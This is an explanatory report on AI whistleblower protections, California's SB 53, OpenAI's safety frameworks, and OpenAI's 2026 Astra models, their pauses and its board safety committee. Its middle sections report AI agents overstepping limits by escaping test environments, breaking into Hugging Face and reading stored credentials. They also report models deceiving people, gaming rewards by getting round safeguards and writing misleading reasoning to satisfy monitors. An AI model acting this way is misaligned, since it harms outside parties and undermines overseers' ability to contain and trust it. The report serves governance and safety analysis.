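In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

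### The four demands of the "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them too little protection because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried them was legal. A company that gave its testers a week instead of a month, for instance, broke no law. The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

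| Demand | What companies have done since |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned equity | OpenAI dropped its terms in May 2024; Anthropic promised that October not to use such bans to discourage public safety concerns |
| Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly adopted: OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, but neither is known to offer a route to an independent expert body |
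| Allow open criticism, provided trade secrets stay protected | Partly adopted: some employees criticise their companies publicly, but broad confidentiality duties remain |
| Do not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No major AI company is known to have agreed |

Companies have the best case against the last demand, because an employee may misjudge a risk and disclosing the evidence for it might help an attacker. The signatories partly anticipated this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But they did not say who would decide that the process had failed. The right gives employees little protection if the company decides, but letting the employee decide means the company cannot rely on its confidentiality agreements.

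OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline. It published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, by summer 2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million, together with their affiliates. Such a company must:

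- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any outside evaluators' involvement
- report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days
- regularly send that office a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models

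The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The company can change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It therefore cannot abandon a promise in secret, though it can still weaken one just before it becomes inconvenient.

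The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If delaying a release by a week would cost a company $50 million in sales, a single maximum fine would hardly affect its decision. The embarrassment of a public case, or a court order, could matter more.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

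An employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

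These rules address some of what the letter's signatories wanted. Anthropic's internal channel is no longer purely a matter of company policy. But the law doesn't protect employees who take a concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. It would not have helped Jones much either, because offensive images are not a catastrophic risk and he published his letter on LinkedIn. Other California law gives broader protection to employees who report illegal conduct, but the signatories had complained that such protections leave out risks that aren't illegal.

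### What the law leaves to the companies

SB 53 sets no minimum testing time and does not require official approval for a release. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had previously written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

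SB 53 also does not require companies to report every loss of control over a model, as became clear in the summer of 2026. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

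According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California that August to strengthen it. Stricter reporting rules would give regulators earlier warning, but they would not settle an argument over whether a model needed another week of testing.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53.

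The European Union's rules are stronger in several respects. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Many do so by following a code of practice that requires a written safety framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented company above, with revenue of $10 billion, could be fined up to $300 million.

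Since the same month, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. They can also protect a person who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. These rules come closer to the letter's fourth demand than SB 53 does, although they don't cover serious risks that involve no breach of law.

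The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill.

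A court could weaken SB 53 instead. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a different Californian law, which requires companies to summarise their training data. It argues that this violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry an appeal ruling could affect transparency laws more widely.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex?

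OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that this rating required. It argued that SB 53 had made the framework binding, so the omission was illegal.

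The disputed safeguards concern misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, such as by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The framework calls for them when a company uses a High-rated model internally on a large scale. The problem could therefore have begun before the public release, while OpenAI's staff were using the model.

OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give readers the impression that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when that level of cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

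The two readings give these results for a model rated High for cybersecurity:

| What OpenAI knows about the model's long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The model lacks it | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| The tests cannot settle it | Safeguards required | Unclear |

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of a task after a few minutes is less likely to carry out a long act of sabotage. But a company that publishes a rule should expect people to rely on what it wrote, and OpenAI explained its intended meaning only on the day it released the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group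 Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the documents were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and no established threshold.

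The other evidence was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular.

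OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

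OpenAI also could not easily argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It had been monitoring internal use for about five months, but the monitoring was delayed and could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. It did say that, based on the monitoring, the model seemed unlikely to act against its developers. The accusation was about a missing precaution, and nobody showed that the model had caused harm.

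California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. The models responsible had reportedly worked on their own for days, which appeared to meet OpenAI's condition about autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were this time (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). His question was fair for the newer models, but their abilities do not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

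### How the Frontier Governance Framework changed the promise

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the document SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. In a September report, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's obligations as a former nonprofit-controlled company, called the new document "watered-down" and pointed out that SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of this weaker text.

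| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest level of danger | OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt development |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators in some circumstances | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
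| Harmful manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, though the approach is "exploratory" |

The last row shows that the new framework is not narrower in every respect. It also has a separate category for loss of control. But OpenAI calls most of that category's levels exploratory too, and expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release.

The Midas Project would find it much harder to make the same complaint under the new framework. A model like GPT-5.3-Codex would probably fall into the middle of three levels for cyberattacks. Nothing in the framework requires a model that reaches this level to have misalignment safeguards before OpenAI's staff can use it widely. OpenAI does promise not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. To enforce that promise, the attorney general would have to challenge the company's overall judgement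 about risk, which is harder than pointing to a missing safeguard.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping two documents, which is that companies would publish fewer safety ambitions if each one could lead to a fine. Anthropic similarly separated the two in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this arrangement, however, employees and outsiders who rely on a company's best-known safety promises may find that the state cannot enforce those promises directly under SB 53.

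The older framework may still have some legal force. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a company could break that rule by advertising a policy it does not follow. It could also be sued under general consumer law. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-ins. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

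Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta wins on the claim about misleading statements, a company could face penalties for breaking safety promises it left out of its SB 53 framework.

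## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: paused training and a withheld release

The break-ins behind Bonta's lawsuit happened while OpenAI was testing models on its own computers. A research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so no launch review applied to it. Staff had to decide whether a warning was serious enough to stop a test. Over the next three months, OpenAI's leaders paused training twice, released the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and cancelled the release of its successor.

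OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the main source for what staff knew before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the decisions in May and June. OpenAI's admissions about those months are fairly credible because they go against its own interest.

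### The warnings before the break-in

In May, an internal team saw that agents (models working through tasks on their own) were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and concluded that the test did not need to stop.

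The test continued until 4 July, when an internal service that the agents had compromised failed. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and told the supplier about the flaw. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Models under test then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out about a week later.

The decision of 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack, and staff had traced the alert to an innocent source. But knowing the source did not tell them whether the activity had stayed within the test. The sightings in May suggested that it might not have, and Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the leaders handling the July failure did not know about them. They restarted the tests without this evidence,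 which their colleagues already had.

The people on call also had to weigh stopping a harmless test against letting a real escape continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a test wastes $200,000 of work, while a real escape left running costs $20 million on average. Stopping then costs less whenever the chance of a real escape is above 200,000 / 20,000,000, or 1%. On these figures, staff who are 95% sure that an alert is harmless should still stop the test.

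OpenAI now expects staff to justify continuing an activity after a critical security alert. Under rules that the company described on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule would probably have stopped the June test, provided the monitoring system had classed the alert as critical, because the activity was real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

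### The Astra finding and the first pause

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Its test results raised a separate alarm. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability, and it announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help
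- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal

OpenAI had promised safeguards for this level long before any of its models reached it. The Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards during development too, so the company could not postpone the work until launch. OpenAI also told the White House it was delaying the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

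Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) was less sure that the company had acted in time. OpenAI now had to contain a more capable model, and its agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, although the company had deliberately lowered some safeguards for those tests.

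OpenAI's various pauses covered different work:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in | Running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | A restricted version returned fairly quickly; OpenAI reviewed other work case by case |
| Two weeks in the summer, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
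| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | As each piece of work met them |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | After OpenAI set new safety and security requirements |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | With no live internet access during training |

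The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company's explanations for it are hard to reconcile. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra's Critical risk. But in *Path to Astra*, it wrote that the pause followed the break-in and was meant to harden the systems it used for training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, before the Astra finding. If that is right, the break-in prompted the pause, and the Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to keep some of the restrictions. OpenAI's safety framework would then have had less to do with the pause than the company implied.

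### Critical on Tuesday, released on Thursday

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Working with experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

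In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), just under four weeks after the first warning.

This timing makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise in the framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not halt everything in August, and it restarted its largest training run four days before confirming the rating. Officially, though, Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI considered the safeguards adequate, so it never said it had a Critical model without them. The dates fit both a generous reading, that OpenAI started work on the safeguards before it had to, and a sceptical one, that it could choose when to confirm the rating.

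The safeguards had improved but still left room for reasonable objections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model, so stopping it depended on the surrounding filters and monitoring. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. Its evidence included a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to attack them 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

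Britain's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result, reporting on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model was uncertain about this and attacked even targets it described as real.

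OpenAI's result and the institute's may both be accurate. OpenAI had just spent weeks studying one failure and training Astra to respect security restrictions, and it then tested for a similar failure, while the institute gave the model other opportunities to misbehave. A developer can fix the fault it knows about and miss a related one, which is a good reason to want outside results before a launch. The institute published its findings more than three weeks after the launch.

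### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment meant to prevent it. The mechanism for stopping the model also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The public learned of the pause several days after it began. OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon presents the halt as a decision made hours later. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, dates the pause from 20 September, so on Friday the company was probably announcing a pause it had already begun.

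OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system addresses the September failure of the stop mechanism, but not mistakes like the one on 27 June, when staff did not order a halt.

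### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, during the second pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The release standard concerned alignment, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests of it. The model deceived people more readily than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Journal's account that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. These faults are more dangerous in a model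 that works alone for hours, because it has more chances to overstep and fewer people watching.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's alignment requirements, not because its abilities were too dangerous. OpenAI's framework lets it release a model at the Critical level with adequate safeguards, and it had already released GPT-6 Astra at that level. It had raised its alignment requirements in August, when it began to ask for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI does not appear to have published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed or the score it got, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell.

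OpenAI has not said which executive made the decision. Jain gave the reasons in public, but under the framework the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, with oversight from the board's safety committee. No public account describes anyone at the company arguing for release. The withheld release is still the clearest known case of internal test results stopping an OpenAI model shortly before a planned launch. The company had merged its safety and research teams only that summer, and evidently it could still act on bad results.

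The decision had a commercial cost. It became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other GPT-6 models the previous week, so it had plenty of new products to sell. The same decision would be much harder for a company with an ageing model and a rival ahead of it.

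Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argued that competitors might release a model with similar faults and that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models. OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell officials after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. Jackson wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether companies could release them. Officials without a financial stake would then have had the final say, but they would still have depended heavily on OpenAI for the test results and the time to study them.

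OpenAI said it would keep GPT-6.1's base model (the model before the later stages of training) and use it for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the faults. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, on 17 November. By then it had ended the second pause, tightened its training systems and introduced new reviews. SecureBio had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found a fault in its refusals, which OpenAI corrected. Without GPT-6.1's scores, however, it is difficult to tell how much of the difference came from a better-behaved model and how much from stronger safeguards around it.

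### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. These reviews matter because internal deployment, in which a company's employees and systems use a model, may begin months before launch. Previously, an employee who thought a model was unsafe had no obvious occasion to object until the company prepared to sell it.

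OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which replace a general impression that a model is under control with specific claims that a reviewer can challenge one at a time. A safety case for the July tests might have claimed that agents could not reach the internet, that monitoring would reveal any attempt, and that staff would then stop the test. The team that saw agents online in May could have disproved the first claim, and the on-call decision in June would have disproved the third.

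A safety case works only if someone shows it to the people who have evidence against it. OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs, but the leaders who resumed testing had not heard about them. Even a well-written safety case could omit such signs if its writers had not heard about them.

The reviews also come too late for some dangers. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which only a few employees used, caused its damage during testing, when a review before wider staff use might not yet have taken place. OpenAI therefore needs adequate safeguards while it is still learning what a model can do, when it has the least evidence about which ones are adequate.

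OpenAI found that training had contributed to the problem. When their normal tools were missing or broken, some agents learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Reviewers who saw only the finished model's test scores might have missed how it had learned to get them.

### What employees told Axios in November

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

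The sources said that models trained by reinforcement learning become better at winning rewards by cheating, including by getting round safeguards. They also said that the most advanced models reveal less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

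Employees disagreed about what to do. Mills describes three options:

| Option | What it would prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most capable models inside the company | Direct misuse by the public | Harm from the models' own actions during testing and staff use |
| Offer outsiders products built on the models, for example for science or business, without general access to the models | Some of the misuse | The same internal risks, plus misuse of the products |
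| Stop training new models | The risks of still more capable models | The risks of those that already exist |

Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, which would make the first two options temporary. Others doubted this and wanted to stop training altogether. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

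Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and they are unlikely to have all misunderstood the debate, so the disagreement is real and fairly widespread. But we can't tell from them what share of either company's staff holds these views, or whether the people who run the tests do. The sources were anonymous, some may have worked outside the two companies, and people worried about a model have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who are content with it.

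OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These requirements address the fear that it would rush a dangerous model to market, but not the argument for ending training. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to do more security work.

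Anthropic had sounded more confident in August, when OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim was doubtful even then, because the company had already begun to disclose that its models had broken into real systems during testing.

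By late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Sam Altman had praised the proposal on X, as Mills noted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan later offered to collaborate, but objected that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

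### Does keeping a model internal avoid the dispute?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two ways a model could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. Malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the first danger, except for the risk of theft or dishonest employees. The second danger remains, as OpenAI acknowledged by applying its safeguards against unauthorised actions to internal development as well as release.

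The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence of this danger. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the internal-only research model played the main role. Models under test also got into OpenAI's own systems that month and read hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, according to Fortune (2026). Internal use made this easy because no customers depended on the model, but OpenAI first had to notice the attack.

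An unreleased model may also run with weaker safeguards than a public one, because researchers sometimes turn protections off to see what it can do. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running its non-public models with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

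This can outweigh the smaller number of users. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model attacks the systems around it once in 10,000 sessions without those protections and once in a million with them. A company that runs a million unprotected sessions internally should expect 100 attacks, compared with 50 if it released the model with the protections and the public ran 50 million sessions. Stronger isolation could stop the internal attacks from reaching anyone else, so a company that keeps its models private needs especially strong containment.

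Users and outside researchers can find faults that a company's own tests missed, as they did after OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but not if the company keeps the model secret. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should test the research model and no warning that it might be at risk.

If a model stayed internal, employees would therefore argue about how many colleagues could use it, which systems it could reach and whether it could help build its successor. Those permissions can expand gradually, with no launch date to force a decision, so an objector may find it hard to say which step went too far. OpenAI's review before staff use gives people one definite point at which to object. Even if employees persuaded the company to stop training new models, they would still have to agree on what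 to do with the ones it already had.

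## OpenAI's board safety committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors, can halt a release even when the company's rules allow it, so executives did not have final authority over the Astra models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for delays. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee asked to delay, or what part it played in that summer's decisions.

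### How the committee began

OpenAI announced the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after launching GPT-4o and soon after Jan Leike resigned (OpenAI, 2024). The company had recently begun training its next major model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days.

Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI and were reviewing processes they ran themselves. They were Sam Altman, who was also a director, and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The other three were directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board and led the committee. The six insiders knew the work well, but an employee who thought Altman was rushing a release would have been appealing to a committee that included him.

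The committee became more independent over the next few months. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. OpenAI then added Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how AI systems fail under attack. In September 2024, Kolter replaced Taylor as chair and Altman left the committee. The board set out the committee's authority in an unpublished written decision dated 15 September.

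### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI originally planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal duties to protect charities' purposes and assets, investigated the plan for more than a year. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and held about 26% of the company.

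Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company (California Department of Justice, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms, including these two.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The committee reviews safety and security practices in developing and deploying models | How broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security" |
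| Approval | A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The terms of the contract, and the earlier practice on which it is based |
| Halting a release | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | Whether the committee can also halt a training run or an internal test |
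| Information | The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information its directors receive | What happens if management has not told those directors about a problem |
| Resources | The company must provide the staff and technology the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge; the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement | What the company has provided |

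The approval right could matter most shortly before a launch. Unlike the Safety Advisory Group, the committee can delay a release that needs its approval by waiting for better evidence.

The committee could also stop a model that passed every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if, for example, it thought the tests were rushed. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped the flattering ChatGPT update or the adult mode, because OpenAI has not said whether psychological harm counts as a safety reason to stop a release.

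The committee's powers are only partly protected. The nonprofit's board must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his consent. Disputes over OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general go to a court in San Francisco. Only they are parties, so a tester who thinks the committee has failed in its duty cannot use the agreement to sue.

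### A rule against weighing profits

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI agreed to a stricter rule for safety and security issues, under which its directors may consider only the company's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The rule also applies to the committee's decisions.

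Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost OpenAI $100 million in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. Under the normal rule, a director could vote against the delay because it cost too much. At OpenAI, the director must ignore the investors' loss and ask which choice is better for humanity.

In practice, financial considerations can still enter the argument as part of the mission. Taylor explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit's stake becomes more valuable as the company succeeds, and that the nonprofit will use that wealth for philanthropy. By one estimate, the stake was worth about $190 billion after OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026. If delaying a release reduced the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend over the following year.

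The rule seems to exclude that argument, because the nonprofit is a stockholder too. It does not exclude the more common argument that a delay would help a less careful competitor, because a director can sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead. OpenAI's charter partly addresses this by promising that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead. But that promise would not apply to a careless competitor, and the company has said little publicly about how it would apply it to a careful one.

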